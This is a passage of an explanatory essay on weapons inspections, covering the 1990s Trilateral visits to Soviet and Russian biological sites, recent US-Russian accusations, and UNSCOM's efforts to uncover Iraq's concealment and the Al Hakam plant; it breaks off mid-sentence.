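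In the statement, Russia said it had stopped offensive research, dismantled the production lines, closed the test sites and dissolved the responsible department of the Defence Ministry. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The governments also planned working groups on subjects such as converting weapons plants and exchanging scientists, but according to Kelly only the visits took place.

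The sources differ on whether Russia also promised access to military sites. CISSM says the statement promised it, while Kelly's summary mentions only non-military sites. But Kelly also writes that talks soon centred on how to visit military sites, so all three governments must have regarded such visits as part of the agreement.

First, in November 1992, a commission held an inquiry into the Leningrad institute on Yeltsin's orders, with American and British observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics on the commission watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on at the time. Kelly says the observers were deeply frustrated by how superficial the inquiry was and by the work still going on at the institute.

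| Date | Host | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Soviet Union | Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad |
| December 1991 | United States | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Swiftwater |
| November 1992 | Russia | The Leningrad institute, during the Russian inquiry |
| Autumn 1993 | Russia | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Russia | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | United States | Two Pfizer sites and the Plum Island animal disease centre |
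| March 1994 | Britain | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

Kelly dates the visits to Pokrov and Berdsk to October 1993. A British minister's answer to Parliament in Hansard (1994) dates them to September, and may be more reliable because he gave it only months after the visits. In all, there were nine visits to Soviet and Russian sites and eight to Western ones, although only one side had admitted breaking the treaty.

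### Where does a site end?

Each round of visits covered four sites, so the definition of a site affected how much the visitors could see. The factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk each shared a location with other organisations that worried the visitors. The Russians used a legal definition that made each neighbouring organisation a separate site, and they would open it only if the visitors gave up one of their other choices. At Pokrov, they denied that the institute had any connection with a related one.

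Even so, Kelly reports that all three places showed signs of biological work since 1975, when the BWC came into force:

- They had large-scale production lines in buildings reinforced against attack.
- They had chambers for testing aerosols.
- They had far stricter containment than their current work needed.
- They had space set aside for lines to fill weapons.

The space for filling lines is the strongest evidence, because a vaccine factory has no use for it. The other signs are weaker, since a government might reinforce an ordinary medicine plant to keep it running in a war. The visitors saw the space but no filling lines, which fits the Politburo's earlier decision to remove the lines and keep the rest.

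### The visit to Pfizer

For the return visits of February 1994, Russia chose two sites that belonged to the American drug company Pfizer. One was at Vigo, Indiana, where the United States had built a plant by the end of the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons. The Russians found 1940s equipment in ruins left standing because of the cost of demolition. A week later they visited Pfizer's site at Groton, Connecticut.

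Kelly thinks the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to expose commercial secrets. Pfizer feared its secrets would be exposed, and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The dispute alarmed the whole American drug industry. Kelly gives the industry's hostility as one reason the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the BWC in 2001.

The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The Russians said they were worried that the company made anthrax. It had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops during the Gulf War. The company dealt easily with the Russians' requests for access, with advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence on hand. Kelly says the company could show that it had never done anything the treaty bans.

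### How the talks ended

By 1994 the three sides were negotiating more than they were inspecting. In London that April, the United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their former weapons programs, but Russia did not. Russia's presentation in October fell well short of what the other two expected. Meanwhile the negotiators worked on "Rules of the Road" for future visits. These limited each visit to two days, kept the narrow definition of a site and required both sides to agree on the visit's purpose beforehand.

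CISSM puts most of the blame on the Russian Defence Ministry and its allies in the arms industry, who reversed whatever Russia's diplomats conceded. They insisted on settling every rule and definition before anyone could visit a military site. They also demanded access to the medical laboratories that the US Army and Navy ran in other countries. *Russia Biological Overview*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, adds that many of the officers who had run the Soviet program now controlled the commission in charge of dismantling it.

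Kelly spreads the blame more widely and writes that the process failed for lack of "collective resolve". The Russian military clearly obstructed it, but the Western governments also stopped pushing. The United States and Britain had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The last event Kelly records is an unanswered letter sent in April 1996 by the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state.

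### What the visits proved

The visits strongly supported the defectors' accounts. Kelly says they confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he described, and made his account of other places more credible. They also showed that supposedly civilian institutes had equipment and production capacity with no convincing peaceful explanation. Kelly considers this evidence that the Soviet Union violated the treaty from 1975 to 1991, though he says it was not a "smoking gun".

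The visits did not show whether Russia had stopped its biological weapons program. The teams saw only part of Biopreparat, which had tens of thousands of staff. Kelly thought even Biopreparat was on the periphery of the program, supplying the military core with expertise and a respectable front. The Defence Ministry held the stockpiles and would have used the weapons, so the visitors missed the part that mattered most.

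Inspectors saw some changes. Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some of its equipment, and parts of Berdsk and Omutninsk switched to other work. Kelly doubts that the inspections alone caused this, because Russia was also running out of money. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, and Vector lost about 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994. Lack of money may have shrunk the program more than diplomacy did, and a government can reverse such cuts when its finances recover.

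### Kelly's lessons

Kelly argues that inspectors need something to compare with what they see, ideally a full account of the past from the government itself. The yearly reports under the BWC cover only research and development since 1946, which he thinks is too little to judge how large a program was. Without a full account, the teams had to rely on satellite pictures and defectors such as Alibek, whose information helped them plan the later visits.

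When inspectors see only part of a site, they fill the gaps with intelligence from elsewhere, and political views can then influence their technical judgements. Kelly says this happened with the Russian visits. By 2002, Western specialists disagreed on whether the Russian program was running, dormant or impossible to revive.

He also found that short notice did not achieve much. The rules allowed 24 hours' notice, though teams often gave notice on a Friday for a Monday visit. The Russian government sites were clearly ready, because they had known for months that someone might come. Short notice surprised only the private American companies, which had nothing but trade secrets to hide.

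The case for managed access is that almost every laboratory has something it may properly keep private, such as a drug formula or a weakness in an army's defences. Without agreed limits, companies would refuse inspectors altogether, as Pfizer nearly did. Evans Medical shows that the method can work. If a company has to keep a room closed, it can offer records or a conversation with its staff to answer the inspectors' questions.

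But a guilty host can use the same rules. In May 1993 the three governments agreed to limit sampling and recording to protect commercial secrets, and these limits also protected the former weapons plants. Kelly concludes that managed access failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation. He adds that a host who abuses it creates more suspicion, so inspectors do learn something from a refusal, though not what is in the closed area.

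Kelly still wanted governments to refine managed access, and he was probably right. It can clear an innocent site whose owners want to cooperate, which is useful when most suspect sites are innocent, but it is a poor way to catch a government determined to deceive. He expected that no inspection procedure devised by 2002 could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. Only Russia could establish that, by fully accounting for its past and present work.

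### The military laboratories stay closed

In December 1998, American and Russian officers made one more attempt to open the military sites. They met in the Russian city of Tambov and agreed in principle to visit each other's military biodefence facilities, according to Issues in Science and Technology. But the US State Department (2025) still called the main military sites of the old program inaccessible. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts three laboratories that inspectors never entered. One is at Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), north-east of Moscow, where the Soviet army studied viruses as weapons.

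In its April 2025 compliance report, which covers 2024, the State Department states flatly that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. According to the department, Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and can now produce biological agents and use them for a range of military purposes. In May 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies and four companies over chemical and biological weapons, but the two governments held no talks that year on Russia's compliance with the BWC.

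The published evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest. The US State Department cites Russia's incomplete declarations, its closed laboratories, a law against disclosing information about the Soviet program, and expensive renovations at Sergiyev Posad. All of this fits a weapons program, but it would also fit a secretive army with a large defence program. The department is more cautious about Iran, where it says it has trouble telling permitted research from banned work. It is presumably more certain about Russia because it has secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot assess.

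Anyone with commercial satellite pictures can see the building work at Sergiyev Posad. In the Washington Post article *Satellite images show major expansion at Russian site with secret bioweapons past*, Warrick and Ley (2024) reported that construction had begun a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They counted ten new buildings totaling more than 250,000 square feet, according to the Lowy Institute. The Geopost, a news site, reports that experts told the newspaper at least four of these looked like laboratories with the highest level of biological security.

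The satellite images are good evidence that Russia is building high-containment laboratories, but they cannot show what the staff will do in them. NTI's *Risky Business* treats the expansion as a reason for Russia to be more open about the site. By visiting, inspectors could answer some questions, such as whether the complex has explosion chambers or space for filling lines.

### Russia's position

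Russia denies having a stockpile of biological weapons or doing any illegal development or production, according to NTI. The head of the Sergiyev Posad site told the Defence Ministry's newspaper that the site belongs to Russia's "biological defense system", and the ministry says it develops protection for soldiers and civilians. This is the same explanation as the Soviet closed legend. It was false in Soviet times but may be true now, because Russia does have reasons to study defence.

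Russia in turn accuses the United States of supporting work on biological weapons in Ukraine. In June 2026 General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's troops for radiation, chemical and biological defence, said that newly declassified American documents supported Russia's claims about Ukrainian laboratories. He pointed to a map of laboratories there where scientists had studied the microbes that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). In October Konstantin Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry official, said that the Pentagon had supported work on components of biological weapons in Ukraine and that Moscow was waiting for an American reply, according to Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا* (2026).

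A map of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes does not show that anyone there is making weapons. Rtishchev's evidence therefore has the same weakness as the satellite pictures of Sergiyev Posad. The American case is stronger because Russia inherited a weapons program, which its president admitted, and never fully accounted for it. Moscow's record also makes its charges less credible. CISSM cites Soviet Central Committee papers from 1953 that describe how officials fabricated accusations of American germ warfare in Korea.

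The charges about Ukraine also resemble Russia's demand in the 1990s to inspect American military laboratories abroad. Both times, Russia answered questions about its own sites by asking about American activities in other countries. Euromaidan Press' *Intelligence* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence has now made a similar accusation against Russia, claiming to have found a secret laboratory complex on an island in the Tver region. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in the claim.

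Some Russian specialists see the same underlying problem as Western ones. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, warns that without verification the treaty is becoming an arena for political accusations. It notes that Germany, which Russia accused in May 2026 of running a military biological program in Ukraine, failed to submit its yearly BWC report in 2026 for the first time in forty years.

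An employee of a Russian plague research institute died in the autumn of 2026, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). A death at such an institute is not in itself a sign of weapons work. The American government responded much as it had after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, by officially asking Moscow for more information, according to Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026).

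## How did Iraq try to deceive UNSCOM?

UNSCOM could enter any site in Iraq, whereas the American and British visitors to Russia needed an invitation, and it sent inspectors for more than seven years. Iraq could seldom keep them out for long, so it tried to control what they found. In the spring of 1991 it hid weapons, machines and papers, and that summer it secretly destroyed many of the weapons. The secret destruction probably hurt Iraq more than any single lie, because Iraq could not prove that those weapons were gone.

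### How inspection worked

UNSCOM had to find out whether Iraq's declarations were true. Its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains its review of the whole effort, lists five methods: analysing the declarations, visiting sites, interviewing Iraqis, searching for documents and asking other governments for information.

Foreign records were especially useful to inspectors because Iraq could not alter them. More than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks had taken part in Iraq's weapons purchases, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of the programs. Inspectors also read the shipping marks on crates, examined accounts in Iraqi banks and questioned everyone from senior managers to truck drivers. Iraq knew the inspectors had some suppliers' records but did not know which ones, so it sometimes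 named companies the inspectors had never heard of.

UNSCOM inspected sites that Iraq declared and others that it chose from intelligence, aerial photographs and the accounts of Iraqis abroad. An American U-2 aircraft photographed the country from August 1991, and helicopters joined it in June 1992. In the first months UNSCOM often announced a visit 24 hours ahead, though it did not have to. Iraqi officials could use that day to remove whatever they wanted to hide, and bring it back after the inspectors left.

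Long-term monitoring began only after Iraq accepted it in November 1993. Experts surveyed each site and decided how often to visit, whether cameras would help and what Iraq had to report. By late 1996, inspectors based in Baghdad were monitoring more than 250 sites, 86 of them biological, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). Cameras at the most important sites sent live pictures to Baghdad. Inspectors put numbered tags on dual-use equipment, and Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving it.

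UNSCOM let Iraq keep three industrial chillers from the Al Hakam weapons plant for use in hospitals. Iraq then moved one without notice and said it was for a factory production line. UNSCOM noticed and set up a camera to watch the chiller. Monitoring worked less well for equipment that Iraq had never declared. Between April and October 1998, the biology teams found about 150 such items. These finds showed that the inspectors were thorough, but also that Iraq's declarations were still unreliable after four years of monitoring.

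### Declaring only what others knew

On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but said it had no biological weapons. Iraq later said it had 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents at the time. UNSCOM later concluded that a committee of senior officials, including the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had decided to hand over part of the arsenal, mostly the older weapons, and to hide the rest, keep the means of production and deny the biological program entirely.

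*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings, describes the same policy for the nuclear program. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, told the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." A partial confession is more believable than a flat denial and gives inspectors real work to do, but it only works if the government correctly guesses what others know.

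Iraq then had to make each site look as harmless as it had declared it to be. UNSCOM obtained a report from Al Atheer, a nuclear weapons design centre, that recorded how staff had carried out orders to remove evidence, hide documents, alter buildings, invent cover stories and hold mock inspections. Officials also rehearsed their answers before the first biological team arrived in August 1991, and then gave the team ten research papers edited to show only part of the work.

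The most elaborate deception was at Rashdiya, a laboratory for centrifuges, which are spinning machines that enrich uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge program, recalled having to strip the building to its frame, remove the topsoil and build an exact copy with no detectable uranium.

### The uranium separators on the trucks

Iraq had made more progress with another enrichment method, which uses large electromagnets to separate the kind of uranium that bombs need from the rest. It had disguised its plant at Tarmiya well. FAS reports that the plant needed no fence or air defences of its own because it stood inside a large military zone, and that triple filters kept traces of uranium out of the air. But after the war, Iraq had to hide the separators themselves from the IAEA, which ran the nuclear inspections.

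Iraq loaded the separators onto trucks to hide them from the inspectors. In June 1991, after a confrontation over access at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, an IAEA team photographed the hidden equipment. UNSCOM later studied aerial images from that year and found that the trucks used to hide nuclear equipment belonged to the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam.

Moving equipment hides it from inspectors who know only where it was kept, but it can be seen on the road, where its owner has no cover story for it. The risk would have been much smaller with a few vials of bacteria. UNSCOM believed the photographs led Iraq to change its policy within days and start destroying what it had hidden.

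### The papers in the car park

In September 1991 inspectors found documents in Baghdad that described Iraq's work on a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials stopped them from leaving with the papers, which led to a four-day standoff in the car park.

Documents were in some ways more dangerous to Iraq than dual-use machines, because a work plan may state what the machines are for. Documents are also easier to hide. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that had searched Iraq and questioned captured officials, described how Iraq hid them. After the first declaration in April 1991, Kamel had the weapons establishments collect their technical papers. The establishments' security staff drove the papers to a meeting point in Baghdad and handed the trucks over to the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, the service responsible for Saddam's safety. For a time,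 some of the nuclear papers travelled back and forth between Baghdad and western Iraq in a railway wagon. Other papers stayed for years in houses that officers provided.

Iraq often told UNSCOM that the papers inspectors wanted no longer existed. UNSCOM stopped believing this because inspectors sometimes found the papers, and Iraq sometimes changed its story and produced them.

### The secret destruction

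In July 1991 Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. By Iraq's account, the army blew up or buried 85 missiles, more than 130 warheads and eight mobile launchers. Iraq says it also destroyed its biological bombs, biological warheads and remaining stocks of agent. The cease-fire resolution required Iraq to destroy such weapons under UN supervision, but Iraq told nobody what it had done until March 1992, after UNSCOM had said it had evidence of hidden weapons.

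Iraq said it had kept no written or visual record of destroying the weapons because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody." *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes a 2004 CIA review that gives a better explanation. Iraq had falsely declared that it did not have these weapons. It could make that statement true by destroying them, but a record of the destruction would have proved that the declaration was a lie.

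When Iraq finally admitted the destruction, it lied about the details. In April 1992 it showed inspectors what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads, and they counted 43 nosecones. Iraq later admitted that it had scattered about 25 of these nosecones in the pit to mislead the inspectors. Only 20 of the 45 warheads had been chemical; the other 25 were biological, and in April 1992 Iraq still denied ever having any biological warheads.

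UNSCOM at first found Iraq's account of the destruction broadly consistent. It looked again after 1995 and found serious problems:

- Iraq said it had destroyed its missile launchers in July 1991. Aerial images showed that it had not, and in 1997 it changed the date to October.
- Iraq said ten vehicles had taken missile parts to a remote site called Al Alam. Images showed more than a hundred vehicles there.
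- Iraq said it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time. The remains did not fit this, which suggested that it had kept some of them longer.
- A major in the Special Republican Guard had hidden missile production equipment at a villa from July 1991 to March 1992. Iraq had not declared this, and UNSCOM learned of it from the major and others who took part.

Inspectors found fragments from fewer than a third of the 157 biological bombs. They couldn't tell whether the rest had been in the same pit, because Iraq had blown up the bombs and melted down other weapons.

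UNSCOM concluded in 1999 that Iraq had carried out the destruction to conceal what it was keeping. The hidden missile equipment and the survival of Al Hakam support this view. But the CIA later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared items in 1991. Iraq's leaders seem to have "panicked" when inspections proved more intrusive than they had expected, according to a CIA passage quoted in Time. Both explanations are partly right, since Iraq got rid of the weapons but kept some of the means to make more. General Amer al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam who dealt with UNSCOM, later said that the secret destruction had hurt Iraq as much as the decision to invade Kuwait.

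### Warning the next site

Iraq also spied on the inspectors. Former officials told the Iraq Survey Group that the intelligence service bugged hotel rooms, listened to telephone calls and tried to recruit inspectors with promises of future business. Its officers travelled in UNSCOM's convoys with equipment to intercept radio messages. When an Iraqi security officer accompanying the team learned its destination, he warned the site in code by walkie-talkie. A colleague there could use any means to delay the inspectors until the site was clean.

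UNSCOM suspected much of this at the time. Its teams regularly found files missing, rooms freshly cleaned and computers wiped. It also complained that Iraq could predict when and where inspectors would come, which made the right to inspect without notice less useful than it seemed.

The system failed at air force headquarters in July 1998. The brigadier in charge had more than an hour to clear the building while inspectors waited at the gate, but the inspectors still found a document on Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. It suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so UNSCOM could no longer trust Iraq's count of the bombs left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document out of the chief inspector's hands, and a court sent the brigadier to prison.

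The obvious inference was that Iraq still had the 6,000 bombs. Iraqi officials later said Iraq had seized the document because Iran might use it to claim compensation for its dead. This is plausible, since the document described attacks on Iranians.

### Who was doing the hiding?

Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, and on August 20 Iraq led UNSCOM to about 150 crates of documents on his chicken farm. Iraqi officials said he had hidden them with the help of only two officers, and that a girlfriend had just told the government where they were. A year later, the officials admitted they had invented the girlfriend. The farm's manager told UNSCOM he had reported the crates to the Special Security Organization ten days before the handover.

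UNSCOM reasoned that hiding so much for four years required an organisation, and tried to work out which services could have done each part of it. The intelligence service had the foreign contacts to buy parts secretly, the Special Republican Guard had reliable trucks and drivers, and the Special Security Organization could give orders to others. UNSCOM soon found direct evidence for some of this, including evidence in 1995 that the intelligence service was involved in importing banned guidance parts for missiles.

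From March 1996, UNSCOM sent teams to these services' own sites, partly to see how Iraq would react. In June Iraq blocked four of the six sites that one team wanted to enter. While the team waited, a U-2 photographed vehicles moving at guard and security buildings near Saddam's palaces. In July Iraqi officials said that a suspicious convoy had carried concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles, but they later refused to show the pillars.

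The convoys showed that Iraq was moving something it wanted to hide from inspectors, but not what it was. By January 1999, several informants had given UNSCOM similar accounts of how the system worked. The officials questioned after 2003 confirmed much of this for the years before 1995, but not for later years.

| Question | UNSCOM in January 1999 | Iraqi testimony to the Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
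| Who gave the orders? | A small committee under Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud | Kamel and Saddam's son Qusay, up to 1995 |
| Who did the work? | A special unit, with the Special Security Organization in a key role | The Special Republican Guard and Special Security Organization, with security staff from the arms industry |
| When did it end? | No evidence that it had ended | The main effort ended in August 1995, but officials went on hiding some papers |
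| What was left to hide? | Possibly weapons, parts and documents | Records of old programs, and secrets about Saddam's security |

The later testimony is more detailed and includes the names of the officers who moved the crates. A colonel in the Special Republican Guard had orders to burn the documents, and his men spent nearly two days burning about a quarter of them. Then someone decided to blame Kamel, and a convoy took the rest to his farm at night. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

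These witnesses were often prisoners, and they had good reason to blame Kamel and Qusay, who were both dead. But the Iraq Survey Group's findings after the invasion fit their claim that Iraq was no longer hiding an arsenal. UNSCOM seems to have been right about the organisation but wrong about how long it kept hiding weapons.

Some of the later obstruction may have happened without orders from the top. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders had poor control over their subordinates. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's notice for Braut-Hegghammer's seminar of the same title. A scientist with old papers at home might well have feared punishment more for admitting it than for keeping quiet. From outside, such concealment would have looked much like a central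 plan.

### Palaces and the end of inspections

In June 1996 Iraq and UNSCOM agreed on special procedures for inspecting sensitive sites, but Iraq claimed some areas as "presidential" and kept inspectors out of them. The dispute grew on 29 October 1997, when Iraq announced new conditions for its cooperation (UNSCOM 1998). It barred American inspectors and threatened to shoot down the U-2 surveillance plane, then gave way in November. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated separate rules in Baghdad for visits to the presidential palaces.

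The truce did not last long. In June, news leaked that a laboratory had found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of missile warheads, although Iraq had always denied putting VX in weapons. The Iraq Survey Group reported that later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Al-Saadi said Iraq lost faith in UNSCOM after this. The quarrel over the air force document followed in July.

Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August and stopped all of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring, on 31 October. It backed down on 14 November under the threat of American air strikes. On 15 December Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress. The inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December. Iraq then declared that UNSCOM would never return.

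### Was Iraq right to complain?

In September 1996, Iraq's foreign minister accused the United States of using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence. UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, called the charge baseless. But in early 1999, news reports described how American intelligence agencies had been involved in UNSCOM's activities. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

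The charge of spying was serious because UNSCOM was by then studying the services that protected Saddam. The Washington Institute points out that the Special Republican Guard both guarded the regime and oversaw the concealment of weapons. A map of its depots, radio links and convoys would help inspectors look for missiles, but also help anyone planning a coup or an air strike. Security officers later said that during inspections they had hidden war plans, staff lists and papers about Saddam's family. Iraq therefore had a reason to block inspectors even where it had no weapons, so its refusals were weaker evidence of hidden weapons than they seemed.

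UNSCOM could hardly have avoided the problem altogether. It depended on governments for much of its intelligence, and the United States, which had the most to offer, wanted Saddam gone. But Iraq made its false declarations of April 1991 before UNSCOM had inspected anything, so the spying charge does not excuse them.

Iraq's other main complaint was that honesty would bring no reward. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam says he has given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq accepted monitoring in 1993, hoping that the sanctions would end, but they did not. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that disarmament alone should not end the sanctions, although Resolution 687 had tied the lifting of the oil embargo to disarmament. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek the removal of Saddam's government. Saddam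 told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Ekeus later said that politics would have prevented American leaders from lifting the sanctions.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* makes this the main explanation for Iraq's behaviour. It fits 1996–98 well, when Iraq had little left to gain from UNSCOM. It fits the spring of 1991 less well, because Iraq could not yet have known that the United States would give it little reason to be honest. Iraqi leaders then expected inspections and sanctions to end quickly, and hid things anyway. Several of Saddam's former ministers and aides also thought that he meant to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

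### What UNSCOM destroyed

Despite the deception, UNSCOM disposed of a large arsenal. In July 1991 it supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and six launchers that Iraq had declared. Between 1992 and 1994, mostly at Iraq's main chemical weapons site, it supervised the destruction of:

- more than 480,000 litres of chemical agent
- 28,000 chemical munitions
- about 1.8 million litres and more than a million kilograms of the chemicals used to make such agents

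Iraq cooperated well in this work, which concerned weapons it had already admitted having. Inspectors also forced it to admit much that it had left out, and its account of the chemical program grew from 88 pages in 1992 to 440 in 1996.

UNSCOM had less success with the biological weapons themselves. In 1991 inspectors at the chemical site supervised the destruction of 56 empty bombs that Iraq had described as chemical. Iraq later said that about 36 of the 58 bombs found there had been meant for biological agents, so UNSCOM had probably destroyed biological bombs unknowingly. UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam in 1996.

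In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that it still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the resolutions required Iraq to account for its weapons and Iraq controlled most of the evidence. But Iraq had destroyed some of that evidence in 1991, so by 1998 it might have been unable to prove even an honest account. For missiles and chemical weapons, UNSCOM could compare Iraq's totals with what inspectors had found. It did not attempt a material balance for biological weapons, because it had no reliable figures for what Iraq had made or destroyed.

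## How did import records expose the Al Hakam plant?

Al Hakam, near Latifiyah, south of Baghdad, was the main factory of Iraq's biological weapons program. Iraq told inspectors that the plant made animal feed. UNSCOM doubted this from its first visit in autumn 1991 but could not disprove it for three years. It made its breakthrough by comparing the amount of growth media Iraq had bought abroad with the amount Iraqi hospitals could use.

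### A feed plant with guard towers

Iraq later said that officials chose the site in March 1988 and that builders had largely finished the production buildings by that September. The designers copied the layout of Muthanna, Iraq's chemical weapons complex, and kept research well away from production. UNSCOM reported this history in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995). From 1989, staff at the plant made anthrax and botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyses muscles.

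The site was roughly three by six kilometres, according to UNMOVIC. It had guard towers along a barbed-wire fence and a tyre shredder at the gate. In 1990 workers painted the buildings and tanks khaki, raised a seven-metre bank of sand around the production area and built six decoys for the cold stores.

In the summer of 1991 Iraq removed the obvious traces of weapons work and turned Al Hakam into a civilian plant. Its main product was supposed to be single-cell protein, an animal feed made of dried microbes. The plant later added a biopesticide made from bacteria that kill insects. Both products need fermenters and dryers, and several people told the Iraq Survey Group that the pesticide work was meant to justify keeping the equipment.

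Iraq kept changing its story about Al Hakam. In May 1991 it said that staff were repairing old imported equipment, which might one day make vaccines or protein. In September it said the plant had been working on protein since 1989. In November it said the plant would make enzymes to add to feed.

### What looked wrong

The figures for animal feed made no commercial sense. Rihab Taha, the scientist who ran the plant, told inspectors that Iraq needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year. Iraq estimated that the largest fermenter it planned for the site, at 50 cubic metres, would produce about 500 tonnes a year. Even that looks high, because at the concentration Iraq's pilot runs had reached, four to seven batches a week would produce only 100–180 tonnes a year. Iraq never had the 50-cubic-metre fermenter, and the staff had developed the process only in a 450-litre vessel,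 less than a hundredth of the size.

UNSCOM published other oddities in an earlier United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated April 1995:

- Iraq said it had meant to build one of the world's largest protein plants, but it could not produce a single public announcement of the project. No foreign contractor had ever visited.
- The animal house had filters to clean the air going in and out. Iraq said they stopped animal diseases from spreading, but UNSCOM saw no need for them if the animals were there only to eat the feed.
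- A supplier said that Iraq had ordered similar filters for the laboratories. Iraq denied it, and said it had lost the page of the plans that showed the ventilation.
- Iraq had told the seller of one fermenter that it would go to a different site, under a different organisation.

The scientific records did not support Iraq's account either. In 1991 Iraq gave inspectors research reports dated 1980 to 1983, years before Al Hakam existed. UNMOVIC thinks they came from an older protein plant at Taji. When UNSCOM analysed the pesticide in 1995, it found that the strain lacked the genes for the proteins that kill insects, so the pesticide could not have worked. The inspectors kept this finding to themselves and did not know whether the Iraqi scientists were aware of the defect.

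None of this proved that Al Hakam had made weapons, because a badly planned and secretive state project can look much the same. In 1991 and 1992 UNSCOM noted the plant's dual-use equipment but found no conclusive evidence of a link to weapons, according to the United Nations' *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). By April 1995 UNSCOM had sixteen cameras at Al Hakam, but they could not show what the staff had done there before the war.

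Some of the civilian work was real. Engineers from several state companies spent years trying to build a spray dryer for the protein, and once tried to repair a damaged one with fuel injectors from a missile engine. In June 1995 Iraqi officials went abroad to ask about buying a complete protein factory. They invited a foreign team to Iraq at the end of September, almost three months after Iraq had admitted what Al Hakam was for. UNMOVIC found it hard to tell whether this work was an elaborate cover or whether Iraq meant to make feed when it was not making weapons.

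Foreign governments could also mistake a civilian plant for a weapons plant. In January 1991 coalition aircraft bombed an infant formula factory near Baghdad, and a spokesperson called it a biological weapons plant. UNMOVIC tested equipment from the factory in 2003. The only suspicious DNA it found came from a microbe that it also found in milk on sale in Iraq, and UNMOVIC concluded that the factory had very probably never made weapons.

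### A buyer with one main customer

The program did much of its foreign buying through the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID), which officially belonged to the Trade Ministry. An Iraqi directive of January 1986, which UNMOVIC quotes, designated TSMID as "the civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre. TSMID's staff worked for the centre, which took over the biological weapons program in 1987. A foreign company that received an order from TSMID would have seen only a trade office buying scientific supplies.

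TSMID came to buy mainly for one customer, so anyone who recognised its name on an invoice could start to trace the program's purchases. The Health Ministry also had its own import office, so hospital supplies had no obvious reason to pass through TSMID.

Iraq guarded its financial records closely. UNMOVIC reports signs that officials burned papers just before inspectors reached a state bank in 1991. Iraq did not hand over TSMID's ledger of bank payments until 2002, and some entries were missing. Without these records, UNSCOM asked foreign governments and former suppliers what Iraq had bought. The Middle East Policy Council calls the discovery of TSMID's growth media imports, late in 1994, the first breakthrough.

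Israel reportedly supplied some of the sales documents. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Rihab Taha*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, UNSCOM showed Taha papers from the Israeli government recording Iraq's purchase of ten tons of growth media from the British company Oxoid. This is weak evidence, and UNSCOM's own reports from 1995 and 1996 credit "supporting Governments" for such help without naming Israel.

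### A 195-year supply

In the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned about Iraq's biological work. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), it also tried to draw up a material balance for the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. Iraq admitted to very large imports of media but said they were for hospital laboratories. UNSCOM's figures show why this could not be true:

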